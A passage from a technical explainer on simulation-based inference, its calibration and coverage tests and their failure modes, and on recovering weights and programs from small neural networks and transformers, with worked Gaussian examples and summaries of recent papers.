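The accuracy of the estimate depends on everything else about the network being known. A network with half as many connections, each twice as strong, would probably have similar firing rates, so an error in the assumed strength would lead to an error in p. Charitat and colleagues tested a milder error by removing one of the two connections between every pair of neurons that excited each other. The method correctly estimated the new, slightly lower share of connections, but did not indicate that the simulator's assumption of independent connections was now false. Charitat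 and colleagues call their model a toy and don't expect it to fit real recordings. A real circuit would also contain inhibitory neurons, which lower other neurons' firing rates.

### Recovering properties of headlines from a brain emulator

A neural network can be part of the simulator. *Inverting Foundation Models of Brain Function with Simulation-Based Inference* (Bracher, Intes and Radev, 2026) uses TRIBEv2, a trained network that predicts an average person's brain responses to what they see, hear and read. The paper examines whether these predicted responses contain enough information to recover six properties of a text.

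For each example, they drew six scores between 0 and 1 from a uniform prior and chose one of ten topics, such as sports or weather. A language model then wrote five headlines to match the scores. A speech synthesiser read the headlines aloud, and TRIBEv2 used both the text and the sound to predict a sequence of responses at 20,484 points on the surface of the brain. The unknown θ is the list of six scores, and x is the sequence of predicted responses.

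The researchers generated 10,000 training examples with GPT-5.4 Nano and another 10,000 with Gemma 4 E4B, two small language models from 2026. They trained one network on each set and a third on both. A fixed projection reduced the 20,484 values at each moment to 4,096, and a summary network turned the sequence into 128 numbers. The summary network averaged over time because successive responses were so similar that more elaborate methods didn't help. Flow matching then produced posterior samples. Each training run took about an hour on one graphics card.

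The test set had 100 new cases from each language model. When the training and test headlines came from the same source, the posterior estimates rose with the true scores for all six properties, but some were easier to recover than others:

| Property | A low score called for | A high score called for | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | Negative words ("Crisis") | Positive words ("Success") | Among the most stable |
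| Arousal | Static verbs ("Remains") | Forceful verbs ("Surges") | Among the most stable |
| Formality | Short everyday words ("Fix") | Long technical words ("Methodology") | Among the most stable |
| Subjectivity | Concrete nouns and numbers | Strong modifiers ("Stunning") | Usable but less robust |
| Certainty | Hedges ("Might") | Definite statements ("Will") | Usable but less robust |
| Dominance | Passive voice | Active voice | Weakest, with the widest uncertainty |

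Dominance was the only property defined mainly by grammar, which might be harder to recover than word choice. The language models may also have failed to vary dominance independently. GPT-5.4 Nano, which had written half of the headlines, estimated the scores of both sets from the text alone. Its estimates of dominance were correlated with its estimates of valence, although the true scores were independent.

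The true and estimated scores fell into two broad groups, low and high, instead of spreading evenly over the range. Bracher and colleagues suggest that the prompts contributed to this by describing each score in words as well as numbers. With scores grouped this way, a high correlation wouldn't show that the network can distinguish a score of 0.7 from one of 0.9. Even if the true scores were uniform, a decoder that only distinguished the upper half from the lower half would reach a correlation of 0.87.

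The estimates from predicted brain responses were more accurate than those Nano made from the text. TRIBEv2 computes its responses from the headlines and their spoken version, so it can't add information about the scores. The posterior network had learned from at least 10,000 examples, while Nano only had written instructions. A network trained on the text with the same examples would be a fairer comparison.

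Recovery was weaker when the training headlines came from one language model and the test headlines from the other. The two models apparently express the same scores differently, so changing the language model amounts to changing the simulator. The network trained on headlines from both was the most consistent across the two test sets, and its errors were smaller on Gemma's headlines than on Nano's.

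To check calibration, Bracher and colleagues drew 500 posterior samples for each test case and counted how many fell below the true score. If the posteriors are calibrated, this count is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 500. The observed distributions mostly stayed within the 95% bands expected from chance, with mild but systematic deviations for several properties, especially in the Nano and combined models. They describe the calibration as approximate, which seems fair. With 100 cases, the check could easily miss 90% intervals that contained the true score only 85% of the time. The test headlines also came from the same source as the training headlines, so the check doesn't show whether the stated uncertainty grew when recovery got worse.

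Bracher and colleagues also applied the combined network to real headlines about five AI-related events from four news organisations. It scored headlines from the Financial Times as less positive than the others, those from the Associated Press as more formal and those from Reuters as more colloquial. The researchers find these differences plausible, but real headlines have no true scores to compare the network's scores with.

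The study recovers properties of the input from TRIBEv2's predicted responses, but not the algorithm that TRIBEv2 uses to compute those responses. The network isn't given TRIBEv2's internal activations. The study also doesn't show that anyone could read these properties from a real brain, since no person heard the headlines. Even the claim that TRIBEv2 has learned to represent formality would need a control, such as the same experiment on a randomly initialised copy.

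### Three assumptions

The trained network's posterior can be trusted on real recordings only if the simulator is faithful, the prior covers the true values, and the summary statistics keep the relevant information.

Experiments on the retina show how much the first assumption matters. *Learning Biophysical Models of Large-Scale Multineuronal Data to Enable Precise Neurostimulation* (Lotlikar, Tanoh and colleagues, 2026) infers the electrical properties and position of nerve cells from recordings outside the cells. It compares NPE with gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters for each cell until the model matches that cell's recording. On simulated cells with noisy currents, NPE recovered the parameters much better because its simulator included the noise and the model used for gradient descent didn't.

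On real cells from macaque retinas, the order reversed, and gradient descent did better than NPE. The true parameters of these cells are unknown, so Lotlikar and colleagues tested how well the fitted models predicted whether each of 37 cells would spike when several electrodes stimulated it at once. The models fitted by NPE were right 87.8% of the time, compared with 89.5% for gradient descent on the same features and 90.6% for gradient descent on the best subset of them. The NPE models also missed 24.5% of the spikes, nearly twice as many as the others. The researchers report that the NPE models matched the real recordings less well. Their simulator treats the tissue around the cells as uniform, although real tissue is not. Gradient descent may suffer less from this because it fits each real recording directly, whereas the NPE network learns only from simulations. Still, both methods beat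 a neural network trained on other cells' responses to multi-electrode stimulation (85.9%), so an imperfect simulator can be useful for prediction.

The prior can cause the same kind of failure. In the Gaussian example, suppose the true θ is 5, which N(0, 1) makes extremely unlikely, and the measurement is also 5. The posterior is then N(2.5, 1/2), and its 90% interval ends at 3.66, below the true value. The interval is as narrow as for any other measurement, so the output gives no sign of the error. A very broad prior avoids this but wastes simulations, as when 98% of the chip's random settings gave responses of little interest. A uniform prior isn't neutral either, because if it is uniform over a parameter, it is not uniform over the parameter's square.

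Poor summaries cause a different problem, because the posterior can be perfectly calibrated but much less informative. If we keep only the size of x and drop its sign, a measurement of 2 gives a posterior with two peaks, near −1 and 1, which is correct for someone who knows only the size. Deistler and colleagues note that researchers sometimes discard information on purpose, keeping only features that they expect the simulator to reproduce well. A summary network is trained without such knowledge of the real system, so it may rely on details that exist only in the simulator.

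Deistler and colleagues list applications of SBI in neuroscience, cognitive science, biology, the social sciences and physics, but not to the internals of language models. For language models, part of the first assumption would be easy to meet, since anyone with the weights can compute the activations exactly. Choosing the prior would be harder, because it would have to be a distribution over mechanisms that trained networks could plausibly use. Programs compiled with Tracr could supply training pairs, but they bear little resemblance to trained models. Decoders that take weights as input have the same problem.

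## Coverage tests of inferred posteriors and where they fail

A network trained by neural posterior estimation (NPE) outputs a distribution for every recording, even when that distribution is wrong. Nobody knows the true parameters behind a real recording, so researchers usually test the network on simulated recordings, whose parameters they know.

Testing a posterior on a single simulated recording can mislead. In the Gaussian example, θ comes from N(0, 1) and the simulator adds noise of variance 1, so the true posterior is N(x/2, 1/2) and its 90% interval is x/2 ± 1.163. If the tester sets θ to 0 and the noise is 2.5, the interval runs from 0.09 to 2.41 and misses the true value, even though the posterior is correct. A faulty program that used a variance of 10 for both the prior and the noise would output N(1.25, 5), whose 90% interval contains 0. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues use a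 similar example in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) to argue that a test needs many true values, drawn from the prior.

### Ranking the true value

Their procedure, simulation-based calibration (SBC), works as follows:

1. Draw a true value θ from the prior.
2. Simulate data x from it.
3. Draw L samples from the inferred posterior for x.
4. Count how many samples are smaller than the true value. This count is the rank, a whole number from 0 to L.
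5. Repeat this many times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the posterior is right, the true value and the L samples are L + 1 draws from the same distribution, so the true value is equally likely to take any place among them. With nine samples, each rank from 0 to 9 should occur in about 10% of the repeats. A wrong posterior changes the histogram in a way that indicates the error. These are the shares for the Gaussian example, with many samples and the ranks grouped into tenths:

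| Inferred posterior | Lowest tenth | Each of the two middle tenths | Highest tenth | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(x/2, 1/2), correct | 10% | 10% | 10% | Flat |
| N(x/2, 1/10), too narrow | 28% | 5% | 28% | U |
| N(x/2, 2), too wide | 0.5% | 19% | 0.5% | Hump |
| N(x/2 + 1/2, 1/2), too high | 28% | about 8% | 2% | Slope |

When the posterior is too narrow, the true value often falls above or below nearly all the samples, so its rank among them is often at one end of the histogram or the other. When the posterior is too wide, the ranks cluster in the middle. A posterior that is too high puts most samples above the true value, which makes low ranks common, and one that is too low makes high ranks common.

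The histogram also needs enough repeats for each bar. Talts and colleagues recommend about 20, so the 100 test cases in the brain-emulator study would allow only five bars.

### Expected coverage

A second test measures coverage at every level c between 0 and 1:

coverage(c) = share of simulated pairs (θ, x) with θ inside the c-region of q(θ | x)

The c-region is normally the smallest region to which the inferred posterior q gives probability c. A plot of coverage against c follows the diagonal if the posterior is calibrated, falls below it if the posterior is overconfident, and rises above it if the posterior is underconfident. In the table, the 90% intervals cover 54% of true values for the narrow posterior and 99.9% for the wide one.

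SBC usually checks one parameter at a time, so it can miss errors in how parameters depend on one another. In the crab circuit with 31 parameters, a posterior that treated the parameters as independent could pass SBC for each one, even though circuits drawn from it would rarely produce the rhythm. Deistler and colleagues recommend expected coverage for such errors because it tests all the parameters together, but it can't show which parameter is responsible.

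A network that ignores x and always outputs the prior, N(0, 1), passes both tests. Its 90% interval is ±1.645, which contains 90% of the true values because they are drawn from the same prior. The ranks are uniform for the same reason. We can detect this failure by measuring the average information gain, the mean of log q(θ | x) − log p(θ). It is zero for the prior and about 0.35 for the correct posterior, which is the difference between their losses of 1.42 and 1.07 in the earlier comparison.

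Coverage is also an average over the prior, and it can be very different at a particular true value. For the correct posterior in the Gaussian example, the 90% interval behaves like this:

| True θ | Coverage of the 90% interval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 1 | 91% |
| 2 | 63% |
| 3 | 25% |

The posterior mean is pulled towards 0, which raises coverage when θ is close to 0 and lowers it otherwise. Values near 0 are common under the prior, so the average coverage is still 90%. This isn't a mistake in the inference, but someone studying a single system with an unusual θ may care more about the last row than about the average.

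In *Coverage is not enough*, Alokda, Porciani and Eggemeier (2026) tested SBI at a fixed true value on a problem in cosmology. They used simulated maps of dark matter to infer how far density fluctuations in the early universe departed from a normal distribution. The method passed the standard coverage tests, but when it was given two summaries of the map together, its posteriors were often too wide, and sometimes wider than with either summary alone. An exact posterior should on average become narrower with more data, so the network had probably failed to use all the information. Their other comparisons are harder to interpret because the conventional method they used as a reference is also approximate.

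### Which failures the tests can detect

An inferred posterior can disappoint for four reasons, and tests on simulated data don't detect all of them:

| Problem | Example | Do coverage tests on simulated data detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| The network approximates the posterior badly | N(x/2, 1/10) instead of N(x/2, 1/2) | Usually, unless errors average out |
| The simulator is wrong | Real noise has variance 4, simulated noise has variance 1 | No |
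| The input is outside the training range | Training used up to 256 measurements, the new case has 1,000 | Only if the test includes such inputs |
| Several parameter sets fit equally well | Only the ratio of two rates affects the data | No, because the posterior can be correct |

### Overconfidence with a correct simulator

Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, measured how often SBI algorithms approximate the posterior badly. They tested seven algorithms on seven simulators, from a queue of customers to gravitational waves from colliding black holes, using 1,024 to 131,072 simulations. For the amortised methods, they trained five networks for each number of simulations and tested them on at least 5,000 new simulations. The other methods infer a posterior for one observation at a time, so the researchers repeated the whole inference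 for 300 observations.

Every algorithm was overconfident on at least one problem. The overconfidence tended to be worse with few simulations and with methods that target a single recording, but running many simulations didn't guarantee calibration. The test data came from the same simulators as the training data, so a wrong simulator can't explain the result. Each problem had at most three parameters to infer, and Hermans and colleagues expected similar or worse results with more.

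Averaging the posteriors of five networks consistently gave higher coverage than a single network did on average. The average is wider when the networks' posteriors differ, which probably explains the higher coverage. An ensemble of five takes five times as much training, and its averaged posterior can still be overconfident, although the method worked well for the crab circuit.

Recalibration takes less work. If the 90% regions contain the true value too rarely, we can find the nominal level whose regions contain it 90% of the time and use those regions instead. For the posterior N(x/2, 1/10), that level is 99.98%. This corrects the average coverage, but the regions may still be too small for some recordings and too large for others.

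More recent methods try to prevent overconfidence during training. Delaunoy (2024), in *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*, describes balancing, a training constraint that favours calibrated or overly wide posteriors. Balanced networks were often either nearly calibrated or underconfident. Delaunoy also used Bayesian neural networks, which treat the network's weights as uncertain. They reduced overconfidence even when there were too few simulations for an ordinary network to learn the posterior well.

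These methods may produce intervals that are wider than necessary. Delaunoy considers this less serious than producing intervals that are too narrow, because a narrow interval can rule out the true value, while a wide one only fails to rule out false ones. This ranking is reasonable for testing scientific theories, but less so when someone has to act on the result. Huseynov, Orabe and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty calibration in Bayesian M/EEG source imaging*, give the example of epilepsy surgery, where too much uncertainty could hide the area where seizures start.

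### When the simulator is wrong

Suppose that the real noise has variance 4, while the simulator still adds noise of variance 1. A perfectly trained network outputs N(x/2, 1/2), so its 90% interval is

x/2 ± 1.645 · √0.5 = x/2 ± 1.163

Since x = θ + e, where e is the noise, the centre of the interval misses the true value by

x/2 − θ = (e − θ)/2

The noise and θ are independent, with variances 4 and 1, so this error has variance (4 + 1)/4 = 1.25 and standard deviation 1.118. The interval contains θ when the error is smaller than 1.163 in absolute value, or 1.04 standard deviations. This happens about 70% of the time rather than the nominal 90%.

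Inside the simulator, the noise has variance 1 and the error has variance 0.5, so the interval extends 1.645 standard deviations on either side and contains the true value exactly 90% of the time. The simulation-based calibration (SBC) histogram is also flat, and running more simulations would not change either result. Talts and colleagues warn that SBC checks only the computation, not whether the model is right.

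Researchers can detect some of these errors by comparing real recordings with simulated ones. In this example, simulated measurements have variance 2 and real ones have variance 5, so a check that flags the most extreme 5% of simulated measurements would flag about 22% of real ones. The check would miss the problem in most single recordings but reveal it in a large collection. For complicated recordings, Deistler and colleagues suggest fitting a probability model to the simulated data and checking whether the real recording is unusually improbable under that model. Researchers can also run the simulator with parameters from the posterior and compare the output with the recording, but a posterior concentrated on the single best fit could pass this check perfectly.

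Detecting a mismatch doesn't show how to correct it. Real measurements would have variance 5 if the noise had variance 4 and θ had variance 1, but also if the noise had variance 1 and θ had variance 4. The correct posterior is N(x/5, 4/5) in the first case and N(4x/5, 4/5) in the second, so a measurement of 5 gives a posterior mean of 1 or 4. No number of real measurements can distinguish the two cases unless we know some of the true values of θ or make a further assumption. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) assumes that the simulator's parameters keep their physical meaning and that something unmodelled has corrupted the data. This favours the explanation with noisier measurements, but the assumption could be wrong.

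*Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025) groups the repairs into three families:

- Robust summaries leave out features of the data that the simulator reproduces badly. Huang, Bharti and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Robust Statistics for Simulation-based Inference under Model Misspecification*, train a summary network with a penalty on features that increase the mismatch. The price is any information that those features contained.
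- Generalised Bayesian inference replaces the likelihood with another measure of fit that is less sensitive to errors in the model. Its posterior no longer follows from Bayes' theorem with the original likelihood, so someone has to decide how much weight the data should get.
- Error models add the mismatch to the simulator. In the Gaussian example, adding noise of variance 3 restores coverage to 90% and gives an interval of x/5 ± 1.47. If the original simulator was right after all, this interval covers 93% and is 26% wider than it needs to be.

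The method in *Robust Simulation Based Inference* (Tomaselli, Ventura and Wasserman, 2025) guarantees coverage even if the model is wrong, but the guarantee is for the parameter value that brings the model closest to the real distribution, which can differ from the true value θ. If a measuring instrument always reads 1 too high, the closest value is θ + 1, and the method gives a valid interval for θ + 1 instead of θ.

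A few real cases with known answers would allow a more direct correction. Suppose we know θ for nine real measurements. We compute the distance between x/2 and θ for each, and use the largest as the half-width of a new interval centred on x/2. The next case's error is equally likely to have any rank among the ten, so it has a 10% chance of being the largest, and the new interval covers θ 90% of the time on average. We don't need to know what is wrong with the simulator. But the width depends heavily on which nine cases we have, and the guarantee applies only to new cases of the same kind. Even with unlimited labelled cases, the half-width for 90% coverage would settle at 1.84, compared with 1.47 for the correct posterior, because the interval is still centred on x/2.

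Huseynov and colleagues tested how well such corrections carry over to new conditions. They inferred the locations of electrical activity in the brain from sensors outside the head, although the known locations came from simulations. Recalibration improved both of their methods, especially the one whose intervals were too wide. But when they applied the correction to data with a different noise level, number of active sources or head shape, its effect varied with the conditions. A correction learned on a few small networks with known mechanisms might similarly fail on a large trained model.

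### Problems outside the training range

A network can also be overconfident when the simulator is right but the new problem differs from those in training. *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) describes a network that infers the parameters of storm surges. For a rare Category 5 hurricane, the network could confidently return parameters that underestimate the peak surge, which the review calls a "silent failure".

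Ko and Domke (2026), in *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference*, measured this effect. Their network receives a description of a statistical model together with the data, and outputs a Gaussian posterior. It can therefore handle many different models without retraining. They trained it on problems with up to 16 unknowns and 256 measurements, then tested its nominal 90% intervals on new simulated problems:

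| Test problems | Number of problems | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the training ranges | 120 | 87.5% |
| 320 to 400 measurements | 64 | 90.7% |
| 384 to 1,024 measurements | 40 | 57% |
| 24 to 64 unknowns | 40 | 74% |

The network received the correct model every time, so misspecification can't explain the low coverage. A moderate increase in the number of measurements did not reduce coverage, but a larger increase did. One likely reason is that more measurements narrow the true posterior, so a small error in the estimate of its centre matters more. If the width is right but the centre is off by about 1.5 standard deviations, a 90% interval contains the true value only 57% of the time.

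Importance reweighting can correct some of these errors. It draws samples from the network's posterior and gives each one the weight

weight = prior × likelihood / probability density under the network's posterior

In a separate test with 400 or 512 measurements, reweighting reduced the average error of the posterior mean from 0.080 to 0.002. With 24 or 32 unknowns, it reduced the error of the mean from 0.134 to 0.068 but increased the error of the covariances from 0.23 to 0.32. Inside the training ranges, reweighting left the coverage of the 90% intervals almost unchanged, at 87.1%.

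Computing the weights requires a formula for the likelihood, which many simulators don't have. Reweighting also can't recover a region of the posterior from which the network draws no samples. Even with 500 million samples per problem, the weights were unreliable by a standard diagnostic for a quarter of the problems with 16 unknowns and one measurement.

Training on larger problems would be a more direct remedy, but it takes more computation, and problems larger than those would still be outside the training range. A decoder trained to recover mechanisms from small networks could fail in the same way on large ones, and calibration tests on small networks wouldn't reveal the failure.

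### When several parameter sets fit

A wide posterior, or one with several peaks, can be the correct answer. *Mechanistic inference of stochastic gene expression from structured single-cell data* (Miles, 2025) reviews a standard model in which a gene switches on and off at random. The model has four rates, for switching on, switching off, producing RNA molecules and breaking them down. Biologists often have only a snapshot of how many molecules each cell contains. Once the process has settled, the distribution of these counts depends only on the ratios of the first three rates to the fourth. Doubling all four rates therefore leaves the distribution unchanged, so no number of snapshots can determine the rates themselves.

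This is a failure of identifiability, not calibration. The correct posterior includes all the combinations that fit, so a narrower one would be overconfident. When the true rates are drawn from the prior, the correct posterior's 90% regions contain them 90% of the time.

More snapshots narrow the posterior for the three ratios, but for any given ratios, the posterior for the overall speed always equals the prior. If the prior for that speed is wrong, more snapshots won't correct it, and coverage tests that draw their true values from the same prior won't reveal the error. Miles also describes more complicated gene models that produce nearly the same snapshots. A posterior over the parameters of one model doesn't account for the possibility that another model is right.

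Conservative training, ensembles and reweighting don't help here, because the data lack the necessary information. A different measurement can supply it. For example, chemical labels that distinguish new RNA from old let researchers estimate the production and breakdown rates separately, just as recording a hidden unit made it possible to infer the weight k in the toy network.

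## Recovering weights and programs

Some changes to a network's weights leave every output unchanged, just as doubling all four rates in the gene model leaves the snapshots unchanged. A method that observes only the outputs can't detect such changes, so at best it can identify the weights up to these symmetries.

### Different weights, same outputs

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs its weighted input if that is positive, and zero otherwise. Take a network with two such units:

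A = ReLU(2·x1 − x2)

B = ReLU(x1 + x2)

output = 3·A − B

Listing B before A obviously changes nothing. Doubling A's input weights to 4 and −2 and halving its output weight to 1.5 doesn't change the output either:

| Input | A | B | Output | A with doubled weights | Output with 1.5·A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 5 | 4 | 11 | 10 | 11 |
| (1, 4) | 0 | 5 | −5 | 0 | −5 |

Any positive factor works, as long as we also multiply the unit's bias (if it has one) by that factor. We could detect the change by recording the hidden state, because A outputs 10 instead of 5 on the first input.

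In *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, Rolnick and Körding (2019) describe a less obvious ambiguity. If a second-layer unit is active only when a particular first-layer unit is off, the weight between them multiplies zero whenever the second-layer unit is active, so changing that weight slightly does not affect the output.

Other activation functions have other symmetries. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), flipping the signs of a tanh unit's input and output weights leaves the network's output the same. In a transformer, an attention head multiplies queries by keys, so doubling the query weights and halving the key weights also leaves the output the same. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) gives the formulas for this scaling and for a similar one in the MLPs of Llama-style models. The scaling changes the gradients of the weights, so a ranking of heads by gradient size can change while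 the model's behaviour stays the same. According to *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), we can also multiply a head's value weights by any invertible matrix without changing the output, if we multiply its output weights by the inverse. We therefore can't learn much from a single value weight on its own.

### Finding where units switch on

The outputs of a ReLU network still contain a lot of information about its weights. In the example, hold x2 at 1 and increase x1 from 0. At first only B is active, and the output falls by 1 per unit of x1. At x1 = 0.5, A switches on and the output starts to rise by 5 per unit. With x2 at 3, the same change happens at x1 = 1.5. The line through these two points is 2·x1 − x2 = 0, which gives A's input weights up to a common factor. The slope increases by 6, which is A's weight on x1 (2) times its output weight (3). The outputs therefore determine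 this product but not its two factors.

Rolnick and Körding turned this idea into an algorithm for networks with several layers:

1. Query the network along long random lines and narrow down the points where the slope changes.
2. Find other boundary points close to each of these and fit a flat surface through them.
3. Check whether the surface continues far away. If it does, it belongs to a first-layer unit. The boundary of a deeper unit bends where it crosses the boundary of an earlier unit, because the earlier unit's contribution starts or stops there.
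4. Follow each bent boundary to its crossings with the boundaries of the previous layer. The size of each bend gives the weight between the two units.

For almost all ReLU networks, this method provably recovers the architecture and the hidden layers' weights, up to order and scale. The proof assumes that the boundaries of every two connected units cross and that the slope changes at every boundary.

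In Rolnick and Körding's experiments, the algorithm recovered the first layer of networks with two, three or four hidden layers, including some trained on handwritten digits. It also recovered the second layer of networks with two hidden layers, although it sometimes missed a small fraction of the weights. These networks had only ten units in every layer except the one being recovered. They concede that adding noise to the outputs would defeat the method.

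Later methods based on the same boundaries have recovered many layers of ordinarily trained networks. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) counts the weights that its extraction method misses, assuming that it has recovered all earlier layers perfectly. Between 81% and 93% of the missed weights had no effect on the output. Most of the others would have taken too many queries to recover, and a few could not be recovered by this method with any number of queries.

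In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) gave their method access to gradients, hidden activations and the target's parameters. It still recovered none of the ReLU units in the deepest hidden layer of the largest network they built. When that network used leaky ReLUs, which shrink negative inputs instead of setting them to zero, the method recovered 51 to 57 units in the same layer. This may be because a leaky unit always passes on some signal, but the advantage didn't hold for every layer and architecture. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) analyses the recovery of attention weights from outputs in a simplified setting.

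### Fitting an oversized copy

A different approach is to train a second network, the student, to imitate the outputs of the first, the teacher. Training usually stalls before a student of the same size matches the teacher. In *Expand-and-Cluster*, Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2023) trained 20 such students on a teacher with four hidden units, and none matched it exactly. Students with at least twice as many units did much better, but their extra units make the teacher's weights hard to identify.

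When a student matches the teacher perfectly, its extra units can take only a few forms. In the example above, a student might have two copies of A with output weights 1 and 2, which add up to the original's 3. It might also have two identical units with output weights 5 and −5, which cancel. Copies of the teacher's units appear in every student, whereas the input weights of cancelling units differ between students. The researchers therefore pool the units of many students, group those with similar input weights, discard small or scattered groups, and merge each remaining group into one unit. In deeper networks, they repeat this layer by layer.

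Martinelli and colleagues first tested this on 150 small networks that they had designed to be hard to imitate. With students four times as wide as the teacher, they recovered 118, of which 111 had exactly the right number of units. They then tested networks trained on images. For a digit classifier with 256 hidden units, they found 258, with input weights pointing in almost the same directions as the originals. The method works with any common activation function, but it did worse on some networks, such as a ReLU classifier of colour photographs, where it found about 123 hidden units instead of 64. It also needs the network's numerical outputs, not just the name of the top class.

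Beiser, Martinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Data Augmentation Techniques to Reverse-Engineer Neural Network Weights from Input-Output Queries*, found that student networks could closely imitate a teacher network with 512 hidden units on its 60,000 training images without recovering its weights. The teacher had about 407,000 parameters, and the images didn't provide enough information to determine them. The students' error was tens of thousands of times larger on pictures of clothing, which they hadn't seen.

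Adding 120,000 altered images helped only if they were of the right kind. The table gives the cosine distance between the true and recovered input weights, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means perpendicular:

| Images used as queries | Average distance | Distance for the worst unit |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| With randomly rotated copies | 0.02 | 0.87 |
| With copies that have biased noise | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 |

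Biased noise makes every pixel brighter by a random amount in one copy of an image and darker in the other. Noise that randomly brightens some pixels and darkens others didn't work, probably because it mostly cancels out in a unit's weighted sum. Shifting all pixels in one direction moves the sum further and reveals more of the unit's response curve. Beiser and colleagues combined biased noise with stitching together pieces of different images, and recovered a 512-unit network from only 5,000 original images. All these results are for networks with one hidden layer and an activation function chosen to have no symmetries.

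A close match on the queries is therefore poor evidence that a student has the right weights, as Biswas and colleagues also stress. The altered images worked because they varied the hidden units' inputs more.

### Inferring connections from recorded activity

Neuroscientists can't usually query a circuit like this, but they can record many of its neurons and try to infer the connections. Martinelli and colleagues list recurrent connections, noise and unrecorded units among the problems their method doesn't yet handle. In a recurrent network, activity travels in loops, so two neurons can be correlated without any direct connection.

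A common approach models each neuron's chance of firing as a function of the recent spikes of all the others, then finds the connection strengths that make the recording most probable. *Reconstruction of recurrent synaptic connectivity of thousands of neurons* (2015) applied this to a simulated network of 1,000 neurons and misclassified fewer than 1% of the possible connections under ideal conditions. *Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks* (2026) reported correlations between true and reconstructed strengths of 0.86 for excitatory connections and 0.99 for inhibitory ones. These correlations don't measure errors of scale, since the correlation would be 1 even if every reconstructed strength were exactly half its true value. The reconstruction also depends on certain conditions holding for the connections, the state of the network and the way its neurons generate spikes.

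Strong coupling can violate such conditions. *A Bayesian approach for inferring neuronal connectivity from calcium fluorescent imaging data* (2011) tested a simulated network in which a few "command" neurons strongly drove the rest. The neurons often fired together, and the inferred connections, even the weak ones, didn't resemble the true ones.

Suppose that neurons A and B always fire together and that either might excite a third neuron, D. A recording of their activity then determines only the sum of the two connection strengths. Strengths of 3 and 0 fit as well as 0 and 3, however long the recording is. Stimulating A alone would show which pair is correct.

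Unrecorded neurons cause a different error. If one makes neuron A fire after one millisecond and neuron B after two, B will always fire just after A, as though A excited it. More data would only strengthen the apparent evidence for a connection that doesn't exist. *SPIDER* (2026), which proposes a method for incomplete recordings, cites a 2020 paper by Das and Fiete on systematic inference errors in strongly recurrent networks.

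### Turning weights into programs

Researchers who have a network's weights may still not know what program the network implements. Thurnherr and Riesen trained a decompiler to recover programs from transformer weights, using about 533,000 random programs of 5 to 12 lines and the transformers that Tracr compiled from them. This resembles neural posterior estimation, with the random programs as draws from the prior and the compiler as the simulator. But they evaluated only one decompiled program per network and didn't test whether the decompiler's probabilities were calibrated.

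The decompiler receives each weight matrix as one token and writes the program piece by piece. In one test on 1,000 new programs, the researchers supplied the correct beginning before each piece. In the other, the decompiler had to continue from its own output, as it would in practice:

| Decompiled program | Correct beginning supplied | Continuing from its own output |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the original | 30% | 26% |
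| Compiles | 60% | 91% |
| Functionally equivalent to the original | 41% | 73% |

The paper's summary reports that the decompiler recovered over 30% of programs exactly and found equivalent programs in over 70% of cases, but these figures come from different tests. In practice, the decompiler would reproduce about a quarter of programs exactly. Some test programs may also have appeared in the training data, since about 5% of programs were duplicates even in a sample of 10,000.

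Programs can produce the same outputs through different steps. In that sample, about 60% of programs gave the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 test inputs, though few were written identically. Some differences are trivial, such as taking the absolute value of a number that is never negative. Others could be different algorithms, which someone studying the mechanism would want to distinguish.

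In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers in the ordinary way instead of using compiled networks. The tasks included copying a sequence, finding its most common token and checking brackets. Their method, which uses no trained decoder, first rewrites the transformer as an equivalent program in a version of RASP, with a variable for every path that information can take through the layers. The rewriting is exact if a linear operation can replace each layer normalisation, the step that rescales a token's hidden state.

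This first program is too long to be useful to a reader because its length grows exponentially with the number of layers. The researchers then remove parts that hardly affect the output, and try to replace the remaining matrices with simple operations such as "attend to tokens equal to this one". They accept the result if its predictions match the transformer's on at least 90% of inputs, where an input counts as a match only if the predictions agree at every relevant position.

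In transformers that could solve longer problems than those in their training data, the method often found short, readable programs. For example, one program for finding the most common token counts how often each token occurs. Decompilation failed for transformers that couldn't solve longer problems. Huang and colleagues think these models use more entangled mechanisms. That is plausible, but the linear replacement for layer normalisation also tends to work better in the models that generalise, so some failures may come from the method. An accepted program can disagree with the transformer on up to a tenth of inputs, perhaps the ones where the mechanism is most unusual.

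### A language model that simulates small transformers

In *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026), a language model with three billion parameters learned to predict a small transformer's output from its weights and an input. The transformers had one layer and about 2,000 parameters each, and assigned four-token sequences to one of ten classes. The language model saw a different transformer at every training step, so it couldn't memorise their weights.

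It first learned to multiply a weight matrix by a vector. Accuracy stayed near the chance level of 10% for about 2,000 steps, then jumped to about 92%. But when it had to simulate a whole MLP block in one pass, accuracy stalled at 45% because it learned a shortcut. The block adds its result to its input, and a classifier that used only this input and ignored the MLP weights scored 45.1%. Without that baseline, 45% might have looked like partial success compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

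Splitting up the computation raised accuracy on held-out transformers to 99.0%. The language model made five passes, each multiplying by one set of weights, and ordinary code did everything in between, including the non-linear steps. This shows that a language model can learn to use raw weights as numbers, but not that it understands how the transformer works. The external code supplied the order of operations, and the language model only did multiplications that a line of code could do exactly. The language model also produced outputs rather than a program, though there may not have been much of a program to find, because the transformers had learned random assignments of tokens to classes.

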